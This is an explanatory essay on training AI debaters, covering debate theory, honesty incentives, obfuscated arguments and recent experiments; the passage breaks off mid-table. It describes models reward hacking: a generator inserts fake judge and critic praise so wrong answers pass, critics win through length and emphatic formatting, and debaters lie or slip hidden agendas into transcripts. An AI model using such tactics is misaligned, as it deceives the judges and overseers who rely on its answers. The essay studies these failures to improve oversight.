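# Training AI debaters without a winner: rewards for coverage, novelty and rebuttal

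## What is an AI debate, and why might it have no winner?

AI debate is a method for training and supervising language models, the systems behind chatbots, on questions that their supervisors cannot easily answer themselves. Two models argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or another model, and the judge decides which did better. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. They hoped that a person who could not spot the flaw in an expert's answer alone might still recognise it once a rival expert pointed it out.

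Most experiments since then have used questions with a known right answer. People also ask AI systems many questions that don't have one, such as whether a policy is fair, whose interests come first, or what a person owes a parent. For these, a good account of the considerations on every side may be more useful than a verdict. But training a model requires a score, and a debate without a winner has no obvious one. No published experiment appears to have trained debaters on a full replacement for the verdict, so the case for one has to rely on tests of its separate parts and a good deal of argument.

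### From a judge's decision to a trained model

In Irving and colleagues' basic game, both debaters see the question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and gives a verdict, naming the winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's equal loss, so each tries only to maximise its chance of winning. The judge's instructions can be as simple as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

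In their example, two debaters argue over where a traveller should go on holiday. The first proposes Alaska and the second Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer, the second debater wins.

Reinforcement learning uses the verdict to train the debaters. It adjusts a model's parameters so that outputs that earned a high reward become more likely. In the simplest case, the winner of a debate gets 1 and the loser gets −1, and over many debates the moves that tend to win become common. Usually one model plays both sides, which is called self-play. As the model gets better at attacking, its copy has to get better at defending. Human judges are slow and expensive, so Irving and colleagues also suggested training another model to predict human verdicts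 and judge most of the debates. After training, the model can give a user its opening answer without a debate, having learned to choose that answer when an opponent could challenge it.

The reward tracks the judge's decision, and nothing in this loop measures truth directly. The method relies on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If the judge has a weakness, a debater can earn reward by exploiting it. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what its designers wanted.

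### The ventilator question

Suppose a hospital has fewer ventilators than patients who need one. Should it give priority to younger patients? A consideration is a reason for or against an answer to such a question. The table lists eight considerations, each weighted by importance, and the weights add up to 40. The weights are invented for illustration. A real panel of clinicians, ethicists and patients would dispute them, and probably the list too.

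| Consideration | Weight | How it bears on priority for the young |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | For: a younger survivor usually has more years ahead |
| Equal worth of patients | 8 | Against: a life does not lose value with age |
| A fair share of life | 6 | For: an older patient has already had years that a younger one would lose |
| Prognosis as a better guide than age | 5 | Against an age rule: a fit 70-year-old may have better odds than a very sick 40-year-old |
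| Discrimination law | 4 | Against: a rule based on age may be unlawful |
| Trust in hospitals | 3 | Against: older people may avoid a hospital that ranks them last |
| Dependants | 2 | Mostly for: younger adults more often have small children |
| Burden on staff | 2 | Both ways: a fixed rule spares staff case-by-case choices but makes them turn people away by date of birth |

Suppose one debater argues that young patients gain more years. The other replies that age is a poor stand-in for prognosis, the first has no good answer, and the judge declares the second the winner. The exchange covered two considerations, worth 15 of the 40 points. Debate is designed to work this way. Irving and colleagues state that optimal play in their holiday example does not list all the relevant arguments. It follows a single line, and a debater who switches to another argument has in effect conceded. If both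 sides are strong, the line they chose is evidence of how the other lines would have gone.

Focusing on one consideration is attractive when choosing a holiday, but a hospital ethics committee would want to hear about the other six rows of the table. Irving and colleagues had doubts about this approach too, because many judgments require a person to combine several lines of evidence. They wrote that zooming in on one of them works perfectly when the considerations combine by some simple operation such as addition, but they were unsure whether it gives the right outcome in general. The weights in the table add up only because somebody designed them that way. Ethicists disagree about whether equal worth and years of life can be traded off on a single scale at all.

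A debate that gave no verdict would produce a map of the considerations, showing which ones support, oppose or qualify others. On a map of the ventilator question, prognosis qualifies years of life gained, since a young patient with failing organs may have few years to gain. Equal worth opposes any rule that ranks patients by age, including one based on a fair share of life. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes a similar system. Each debater keeps a graph of definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims, and attaches counterpositions and uncertainties to the items they threaten. But each graph supports one debater's thesis, whereas a map has no main thesis.

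### Disagreement that outlasts the debate

An incomplete verdict might still be correct. A deeper objection is that, on some questions, there may be no single verdict that well-informed people would agree on. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay on the human side of debate, discusses the answer a person would give with their biases corrected, all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Even then, according to the essay, disagreements about good and bad actions would probably persist between individuals and between cultures. If so, the verdict of a flawless debate could depend on which member of the hospital committee judged it. Two members could understand the whole debate and still disagree because one gives great weight to a fair share of life and the other gives it none.

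Training would repeat that accident thousands of times. A debater rewarded by a judge who cares mostly about years of life has a strong incentive to argue about years of life, and little incentive to raise equal worth except to dismiss it. The same essay describes debate as an amplifier, because a judge who readily accepts statements that reinforce a bias may get even more biased debates. On value questions, one judge's leaning may be a reasonable moral outlook rather than a mistake, but training would still spread it to whatever the model tells everyone else.

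Giovannelli and Kent provide some evidence that the judge's outlook matters this much. Their system lets a user change the adjudicator's ethics and logic, and they report that the adjudicator's value system determined the overall course of the debates. Their debaters revised their positions in response to prompts, without reinforcement learning, so the result is about the direction in which a judge steers a debate, and how far training would move it remains unknown.

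### Two experiments on contested questions

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, asked whether models that sound even-handed stay even-handed when they have to judge. They collected about 900 questions from ten datasets, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste, unsolved scientific problems and political controversies. When they filtered by human votes, they generally kept questions where no answer had more than 70% support.

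Each of five models then took three roles. As an answerer, it could take a side or call the matter debatable. As a judge, it compared two short texts written by a copy of itself, one for each stance, and could declare a tie. In a variant, it scored each text separately out of ten. In the debate condition, two copies of the model argued opposite stances over three rounds, and a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie. The table shows the percentage of neutral answers or ties on 100 topics from procon.org.

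| Model | Answering directly | Comparing two texts | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94 | 18.3 | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90 | 1.3 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94 | 0.3 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 0.3 | 64 |
| Mistral 7B | 99 | 13 | 37.5 |

Radharapu and colleagues illustrate the pattern with the question of whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. The answerer is neutral, the judge of two texts prefers the large circle, and the judge of the debate prefers a few close friends.

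The main result is the drop in neutral answers from the first column to the last, which is large for four of the five models. Every model called more ties after a debate than when it only compared two texts. This comparison is rough because the conditions differ in length and format, but it suggests that asking for a winner causes much of the drop and that hearing the arguments may reverse a little of it. There are exceptions. On a set of ambiguous short stories, for example, Llama 3.1 8B went from 10% neutral when answering to 59% after a debate. The high figures in the first column are also partly due to the prompt, which explicitly offered a neutral option. In an early trial without that option, GPT-4o often picked a side when answering too.

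Another result is more relevant to training. When Radharapu and colleagues swapped in different debaters, each judge's share of ties hardly changed, and they concluded that a judge's stance probably comes from the judge itself, however persuasive the transcript is. That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence, because a judge could keep the same share of ties while favouring different sides on individual questions. They also noticed that the judges often reasoned like utilitarians about moral dilemmas and favoured whatever saved more lives. A debater on the ventilator question would probably find it easier to persuade such a judge of the first row of the table than the second.

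Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied the debaters in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. They started with 300 subjective questions, mostly moral scenarios, and asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each question five times. They counted a model's most frequent answer as its prior belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped every one on which any model became inconsistent, which left 145.

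Before a debate, a model chose which side to defend after reading a description of its judge that the experimenters had written to clash with the model's prior belief. For instance, a model that ranked duty above retribution might read that its judge was a vindictive person. Models abandoned their prior position far more often with such a description than without one (p < 0.0001). They did this without any training, in response to a prompt that told them to persuade the judge. Reinforcement learning would reward the same behavior whenever it won the debate, so training would probably make it more common, although the experiment did not test that.

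The actual judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was given no persona and told to be objective. It made 24 decisions on each question, all on debates in which both sides wrote at the same time, with the debaters, sides and order of presentation varying. On average it picked the same stance 84.5% of the time, where the lowest possible figure is 50%. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's own beliefs played a substantial part. Perhaps they did, but the filter had already removed questions on which the models wavered, and those left include whether a personal trainer should lie about having certifications. A judge could decide against lying in all 24 debates on that question without being biased.

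Two further findings raise doubts about using the judge's verdict as a reward. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. Debaters also won more often when they defended their prior beliefs, yet when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those *against* the model's beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Haiku, the judge, may have favoured the debaters' beliefs because it shared them, but the experiment did not measure what Haiku believed beforehand. Either way, the verdict would have been a poor reward for a trainer who wanted well-made arguments on both sides, because it favoured the side whose arguments GPT-5-chat rated lower.

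### What a verdict is good for

Some choices cannot wait, and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of a driver whose brakes fail and who must immediately swerve left or right. When people disagree but have time, the essay recommends either an action that is reasonable on every view or further deliberation. A map suits that advice well. The hospital does not have that time, because an unused ventilator helps no patient while the committee deliberates. The committee could still use a map to make the choice itself instead of leaving it to the AI system. But if it has only an hour, it might do better with one well-argued recommendation than with eight considerations and a diagram of how they connect.

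Verdicts also make more sense when a dispute depends on facts. Evidence could answer, for example, whether older people would really stay away from a hospital with an age rule. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on ten scientific and technological topics that few members of the public know well. By design, about half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic. After judges read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Accuracy did not improve when a single adviser argued for one answer, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

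This is real help, though 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. Models were less dependable judges. Without any induced belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of conventional statistical significance. The models' mixed results matter more than the human results for a training scheme in which a model does most of the judging.

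Factual points are hard to separate from the rest of a debate, which makes it hard to give verdicts on the facts and a map for everything else. For example, survival statistics bear on the claim that prognosis is a better guide than age. But "better" could mean better at predicting who leaves hospital alive or how many years they then live, and choosing between those is a value judgment. A verdict on the claim would settle that choice without anyone having debated it.

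Apart from the hospital's needs, there is another reason to keep the verdict. Because only one debater can win, each has a motive to expose the other's errors, and the hope that debate produces honest answers depends on that motive. Training without a verdict has to reward debaters for exposing errors in some other way.

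## Why should competing for a verdict make debaters honest?

Irving and colleagues argue that debate encourages honesty because each debater has a motive to expose the other's errors. Suppose a debater falsely tells the judge that an age rule for ventilators would be legal. The opponent can improve its chance of winning by citing the law. A debater that expects to lose such exchanges does better to leave the false claim out, and training should teach it to do so.

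Competing for a verdict makes debaters honest only if lies are harder to defend than to refute. Irving and colleagues illustrate why this might be true with a game in which two players argue over whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. The judge can't see the photograph, but each player may reveal one pixel. The honest player says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar answers that the green is a blade of grass in front of a dog, and the honest player replies that there would then be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Every new lie has to fit more of the surrounding facts, until the players disagree about a single pixel that the honest one can reveal. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in games on their website, but they ran no formal experiment.

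Two of the rules that Irving and colleagues propose help the honest side. Because the debaters are allowed to agree on an answer, neither has to defend a falsehood. A debater can also win by refuting a single point, even if the opponent made several, which makes it risky to hide one false claim among many true ones. Irving and colleagues hope that under these rules both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium. They leave it to experiments to show whether lying is harder in any particular setting.

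### Minimax play and the reach of a weak judge

A debater that plans ahead should expect the opponent to find the best available reply. Minimax play means choosing the move that leaves you best off after that reply. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium, as Kovařík and Carey (2019) note in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, so we can speak of how well each side can do under best play.

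In a debate with two moves, the first debater states *x*, the second states *y*, and the judge accepts or rejects the first debater's answer. If both debaters play optimally, the first wins exactly when there is some *x* for which the judge accepts the answer whatever *y* the second debater states. A third move adds another "there is some" to this condition, a fourth adds another "whatever", and so on.

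Irving and colleagues used this pattern to work out how much debate could expand the set of questions a judge can settle. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Given one helpful statement, such a judge can check solutions it could not have found alone, and the questions it can settle this way form the class NP. If the number of moves can also grow polynomially, optimal debate lets a suitable judge decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most complexity theorists think PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

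Counting primes shows how little work the judge has to do. There are six primes up to 16, but suppose a debater claims seven. It must also state a count for each half of the range, and since the two counts must add up to seven, at least one is false. Say it correctly claims four primes from 1 to 8, but claims three from 9 to 16, which is one too many. The opponent challenges the second count. The debater then has to split its three primes between 9–12 and 13–16, and it puts the extra one in 13–16. Two more challenges lead to the claim that 15 is prime, and the judge only has to check that one number. Doubling the range adds one more challenge. For numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, the judge would do about a hundred small additions and one primality test, whereas counting directly would mean checking more than 10³⁰ numbers.

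The theorem assumes that debaters play perfectly, however much computation that takes. In the prime example, the opponent has to know which half contains the false count. The judge must also be right about the last step. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

### Honesty as a bet on the judge

A simple game shows how much the incentive to be honest depends on the judge. Each of two debaters either tells the truth or lies. If both do the same, each wins half the time. If only one is honest, that debater wins with probability *q*. The table gives a debater's chance of winning.

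| | Opponent is honest | Opponent lies |
|---|---|---|
| Debater is honest | 1/2 | *q* |
| Debater lies | 1 − *q* | 1/2 |

Against an honest opponent, an honest debater wins half the time and a liar wins with probability 1 − *q*. Against a liar, an honest debater wins with probability *q* and another liar wins half the time. In both cases, honesty is better exactly when *q* is above 1/2. A debater should then be honest whatever it expects its opponent to do, and the only equilibrium is two honest debaters. If *q* is below 1/2, the only equilibrium is two liars. At exactly 1/2, the reward favors neither honesty nor lying.

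Competition therefore pushes debaters towards whatever the judge tends to favour. One worry Irving and colleagues list is belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. On a question where most judges start out confidently wrong, *q* could be well below 1/2, and more training would then make the debaters better at lying.

A small advantage for honesty may also be hard to learn from. If rewards are 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, an honest debater who beats a liar with probability *q* earns 2*q* − 1 per debate on average. When *q* is 0.55, that average is 0.1, and a trainer would need about 400 debates to put it two standard errors above zero. When *q* is 0.51, the trainer would need about 10,000.

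Irving and colleagues measured something close to *q* using images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only the pixels the debaters revealed. One debater named the true digit, the other named a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. A search program, not a trained model, chose their moves. With six pixels the honest side won 88.9% of the time, and with four it won 85.2%. When the liar did not have to commit to a false digit in advance, the figures fell to 74.4% and 59.7%. In the hardest case, with four pixels, no commitment and the honest side moving first, the honest side won only 51.0% of the time. The liar also did much better on some digits than others, and found it particularly easy to pass off a 4 as a 9. A single value of *q* does not show these differences, and a trained debater would learn to lie on the questions where lying works.

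Adding a third debater can turn an honest debate into a dishonest one. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models debaters who commit in turn to one of two answers and then present evidence. The true answer is slightly easier to support, but the debaters slightly prefer the human to be wrong. In equilibrium, all of them give the true answer if their number is even and the false one if it is odd. When two debaters disagree, they present equal amounts of evidence, so the truth's slight advantage decides the verdict. With three, any two who agree can outweigh the third whichever answer they chose, so that advantage no longer matters and they all give the false answer, which they prefer the human to believe. The pattern reverses if the false answer is slightly easier to support and the debaters slightly prefer the human to be right.

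### True statements can still mislead

Kovařík and Carey modelled a debate in which nobody lies about the evidence. The right answer depends on some features of the world, and each debater reveals one true feature per round. The judge draws the correct conclusion from the revealed features, but hears only a fixed number of rounds. If the answer depends on no more features than there are rounds, either debater can reveal all of them alone, so optimal debaters give the true answer. If it depends on one more feature than that, the error can be as large as possible.

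An honest debater can lose for quite ordinary reasons. A debater who says that a hospital's protocol meets five separate requirements has to demonstrate all five, while the opponent only has to change the subject. A debater can also raise an objection that sounds fatal and takes several rounds to explain away. On some questions each new argument changes the judge's mind, so whoever speaks last wins. Kovařík and Carey suggest testing whether swapping the order of the speakers changes the result. If it changes much, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. By that test, the second speaker's advantage in Carro and colleagues' experiment is a bad sign.

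Their model works better when each argument is an independent piece of evidence and the judge simply adds them up. Each debater then presents its strongest points first. The ventilator table shows what happens if we treat its invented weights as the strength of each argument:

| Rounds | Total for priority | Total against | Side ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | For |
| 2 | 16 | 13 | For |
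| 3 | 18 | 17 | For |
| 4 | 18 | 20 | Against |

By the fourth round, the debater in favour has only the burden on staff left to raise, which counts both for and against. The other debater raises trust in hospitals and takes the lead. If the debate had stopped after three rounds, it would have covered six of the eight considerations, worth 35 of the 40 points, but its verdict would have been the opposite of the one based on the full table.

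Human debaters behaved worse than these models. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates on physics puzzles that OpenAI ran in 2019, in which one person defended the right answer and another defended a wrong one. The dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case. They often broke the problem down incorrectly, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer.

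Barnes and colleagues responded with stricter rules. Each round focused on one disputed objection from the round before, and a debater could question a copy of the opponent that did not know how the debate had continued. A liar who kept changing the meaning of an earlier statement would then contradict itself. In theory, this cross-examination expands the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, where proofs can be exponentially long. It also seemed to help in practice, though they had so far tested it mostly among themselves.

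Even a verdict that is right most of the time can reward the wrong debater. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, gives the example of a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the truth a higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore replaced the simple win with a scoring rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes. The overconfident debater still gains a little when the claim is true, but loses far more in the 2% of cases when it is false.

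### Lies that neither debater can locate

None of these changes solved what Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument that both sides know is wrong, even though neither can find the mistake.

Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a huge number whose two prime factors nobody has published. The factors are extremely hard to find, but a quick test proves that the number has some. The liar claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there is no factor below some number *X* and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but cannot tell which, because doing so reliably would amount to factoring the number. If the honest debater guesses, the liar divides the range again. At the end, the judge almost always sees a small claim that is true.

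Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that a judge could learn to distrust this particular trick. They were more troubled by the physics debates, where they could build such arguments for every question they had been studying. The debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong, argues for it, and repeats the process. The result looks much like an honest argument with many steps. If an argument has one mistake in a thousand steps and there is time to check ten steps at random, the chance of finding the mistake is 1%.

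This means a debater can know that a claim is false and still be unable to refute it. The PSPACE theorem is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the false half. Barnes and Christiano say that if the debaters themselves are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA. Each of these conclusions has a single proof that a judge could check quickly with the help of random choices. They conclude that, in practice, we can trust an argument if it is short enough to search for mistakes or if it would take many mistakes to overturn it.

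### Making the liar find the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes who has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, divides its argument into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim where it thinks the estimate is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The prover gets a larger reward when the estimate is further off, but only if it picked the right direction.

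Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will most likely pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 0.1, and if it does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. A dishonest prover therefore gains almost nothing from hiding a mistake that it can't find itself.

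Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator in this game can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low without using too much more compute than the prover. They also prove that an honest prover can earn more than that, whatever the estimator does, but only if it can answer every subquestion in its own argument and the argument is stable. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims cannot change its conclusion much. For instance, if two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works and each has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority result has at most a 4% chance of flipping. A chain of 20 steps that all have to hold could fail up to 20% of the time if each step has up to a 1% chance of being wrong.

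An honest prover with only a fragile argument will lose, even if its answer is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol cannot distinguish fragile true arguments from fragile false ones. This is sensible for safety, but it excludes some of the questions people most want help with.

The guaranteed reward may also be too small to train on. Errors can grow by a factor of ρ at each level (4 for the drug studies and 20 for the chain). If the debate has *d* levels below the first, the honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/ρ^(*d*+1). With ρ = 4 and *d* = 5 this is 1/4096, while the last round alone can give a reward of 1. Each extra subclaim in a round also multiplies the estimator's work by about eight. The definition of stability in an earlier preprint caused a mistake in the main theorem, which the 2026 version corrects. The corrected theorem assumes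 that a question has a right answer which could in principle be traced back to human judgments, so it leaves open whose judgment to use when the hospital committee is split.

### Winning with a choice of truths

Even if all of this worked perfectly, and the debaters were honest and the verdict correct, the transcript could still be one-sided. Suppose the right verdict on ventilators is to reject an age rule. One honest debater could win by showing that age is a poor guide to prognosis, and another by showing that the rule breaks discrimination law. A judge would come away thinking about medicine in one case and lawsuits in the other. The game with *q* would reward both debaters equally, because both count as honest.

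*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) formalises this freedom. It gives a debater a task objective, which is to win, and a latent objective, which is any other outcome it might pursue through the debate. The debater maximises a weighted sum of the two but must keep its chance of winning above a threshold. In one example, the debater argues that a bridge is unsafe, and its latent objective is to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can prove that the bridge is unsafe while selecting evidence that points to poor maintenance.

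Holland and colleagues' proof uses a debate about a long computation. At each step, one debater reports the probability that the next bit is 1, and an opponent can challenge any report it thinks is wrong. The judge checks a challenged report by sampling, so it has to allow for small errors. The debater uses this allowance to pass on a hidden fact unrelated to the verdict, raising every report by a tiny amount Δ if the fact is true and lowering it by Δ if not.

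As long as the bias Δ stays below a fixed limit, the debater's chance of winning is within 1.5 percentage points of the probability that the computation outputs 1. The information the transcript reveals about the hidden fact grows in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until it reaches a fixed share of everything there was to learn. Larger biases reveal more per step but are easier for an honest opponent to catch. So the debater can choose from a range of biases that let it keep winning while pursuing its other aim.

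Even with the most favourable constants in the theorem, the limit on Δ is only 1/2400, and the leak would take about six million steps to level off. A debate in ordinary language leaves much more room, because a debater can choose which facts to mention and in what order, but the proof does not measure that. It measures how much a transcript reveals about a hidden fact, not how one-sided the transcript is, and it involved no trained debaters. The theorem does show that a correct verdict, even with an honest opponent checking each step, does not guarantee that the transcript is free of another agenda.

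The usual safeguards do little about omissions. Irving and colleagues would tell the judge to punish misleading statements once the opponent has exposed them, and Barnes and Christiano let debaters argue about whether a set of true claims supports an answer. But an opponent rewarded for winning benefits from mentioning a missing consideration only if it would help change the verdict.

Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge the average error over many recent steps, to catch a bias too small to notice in any one report. If the window is long enough, a debater with a persistent bias large enough for the test to detect wins at most 1 in 150 debates, while an unbiased debater with a correct claim still wins at least 60%. The test requires more work from the judge. It also requires a correct probability to compare each report with, and no such figure exists for how much attention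 a debate on ventilators should give to discrimination law.

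## What has training debaters to win achieved so far?

The first clear gain from training debaters to win came in 2024, and it was small. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had two copies of a model argue for different answers to questions about a short story. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. The researchers also trained a model to persuade the judge without an opponent, but the judge did not become more accurate as that model became more persuasive. Because the researchers assigned the sides in the debates, one debater always had to defend a wrong answer, so the experiment could not show whether debate teaches a model to give right answers.

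### Debate training on mathematics

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind let the model choose its own answer. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a judge model supplies the reward. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model acts as both generator and critic. The generator solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and the critic reads the solution and argues against it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judges whether the generator's final answer is right.

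The judge makes this decision eight times independently. The generator's reward *r* is the share of decisions in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*. If six of the eight favour the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Training never changes the judge, which could solve about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

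Kenton and colleagues knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress. They compared debate with a baseline in which the judge saw no critique, and with training on the right answers.

| Source of the generator's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Program checks the final answer | 1 | 77.3% |

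Debate gained 2.1 points over the baseline, about 45% of the 4.7 points gained by training on right answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate's peak is really higher than the baseline's at 99.87%, but they admit this is overconfident because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent. The 45% is also rough, because the result for training on right answers comes from a single run.

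They care more about what happened after the peak, when the baseline's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy stayed near its highest value. This matters because a trainer who does not know the right answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training then.

To see whether the generator was fooling the judge, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient between the judge's decisions and the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose decisions carry no information. If the judge accepts *a* right solutions and *b* wrong ones, and rejects *c* right solutions and *d* wrong ones, the coefficient is

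(*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*)).

In an invented case, 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts 63 of the right solutions and 9 of the wrong ones is correct 84% of the time and has a coefficient of 0.61. If the generator learns to persuade it to accept 69 right solutions and 27 wrong ones, the judge is still correct 72% of the time, but its coefficient drops to 0.20. The measured coefficient fell steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer in debate.

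When trained without an opponent, the generator learned to win by adding fake comments from the judge or the critic to its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. In one problem, about a secretary who types letters from a pile, the generator overlooked that the secretary might already have typed the last letter before lunch. It then added an imaginary critic who found no flaws and an imaginary judge who praised the logic, and the real judge accepted the wrong answer. Generators trained in debate did not learn to fake comments, though they still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

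Some of the judge's longer resistance may come from slower training, because debate training used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. But both roles seemed to have stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training, and accuracy then held steady. A baseline run at the lower learning rate would help show how much the critic contributed.

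### How the critic took over

These results depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote increasingly long messages and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long critiques. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton with the same title as the paper, reports that accuracy collapsed in those runs. One likely reason is that when the critic always wins, right and wrong solutions both earn zero, so the generator has nothing to learn from.

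Kenton and colleagues told the critic to stay under 50, 100 or 150 words, and penalized it more the further it went over. The critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits gave similar peak accuracy. At 150 words, though, the critic turned to bold text and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the game. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrain the players.

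One drawback of the limit is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain. On the ventilator question, a critic with 50 words could say that an age rule may break discrimination law, but would have little room to say which law or whether a hospital might be exempt.

Instructions restrained the critic much less than the word limit did. Under one prompt, the critic was supposed to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Under another, it was supposed to make the strongest case against the generator. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did under either prompt. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The reward also overrode a bad instruction. When Kenton and colleagues told the generator to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction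 and reached a similar peak accuracy. Any reward used in place of the verdict would probably override instructions in the same way, so telling debaters to be fair won't make up for a reward that favors unfair arguments.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate a dishonest critic because they discard it after training and keep only the generator's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues a case regardless of the truth. A map, however, includes the critic's arguments, so if the critic invents an objection to the equal worth of patients, the hospital committee will read it.

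Kenton and colleagues also discuss a concurrent experiment by another team, in which the critic exploited the judge with spurious critiques while the generator's accuracy still rose. That team used easier mathematics problems, most of which its model could solve before training, and capped the model's reasoning at 768 tokens (word fragments). The generator can improve even when the judge is exploited, because it learns from differences in reward. If the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, right solutions still get more reward on average, even though the judge's verdicts are too unreliable to trust.

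### Human judges and rhetorical tricks

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people see through such tactics. They had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story. One model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used a rhetorical tactic: anchoring the judge on information from early in the debate, logical fallacies, technical jargon or extra length.

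The tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (p = .002), whether or not that side was right. The estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7.1 points to 11.1 points for extra length, and none was statistically significant alone. Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side was using a tactic. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants.

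Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six judge models, so a randomly chosen use of jargon might have less effect. They also did not train any debaters, and trained debaters could find stronger tactics than these four.

Participants identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. But they used only four stories and fixed the order within each one, so the two stories in which that side spoke first may have been easier.

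### What the critique and the rebuttal each add

A debate with many rounds takes a lot of compute, and most of the benefit may come from one round. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming and logic problems without training the debaters. One model proposed an answer, and a critic could agree or disagree with it, so the game was not zero-sum.

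They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages its performance on right answers and on wrong ones, so a judge cannot score well by accepting every answer. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added mathematics problems. The table shows how the judge scored when it saw only the answer, the answer and the first critique, and the full debate with rebuttals.

| Task | Debater / judge | Answer only | First critique | Full debate |
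|---|---|---|---|---|
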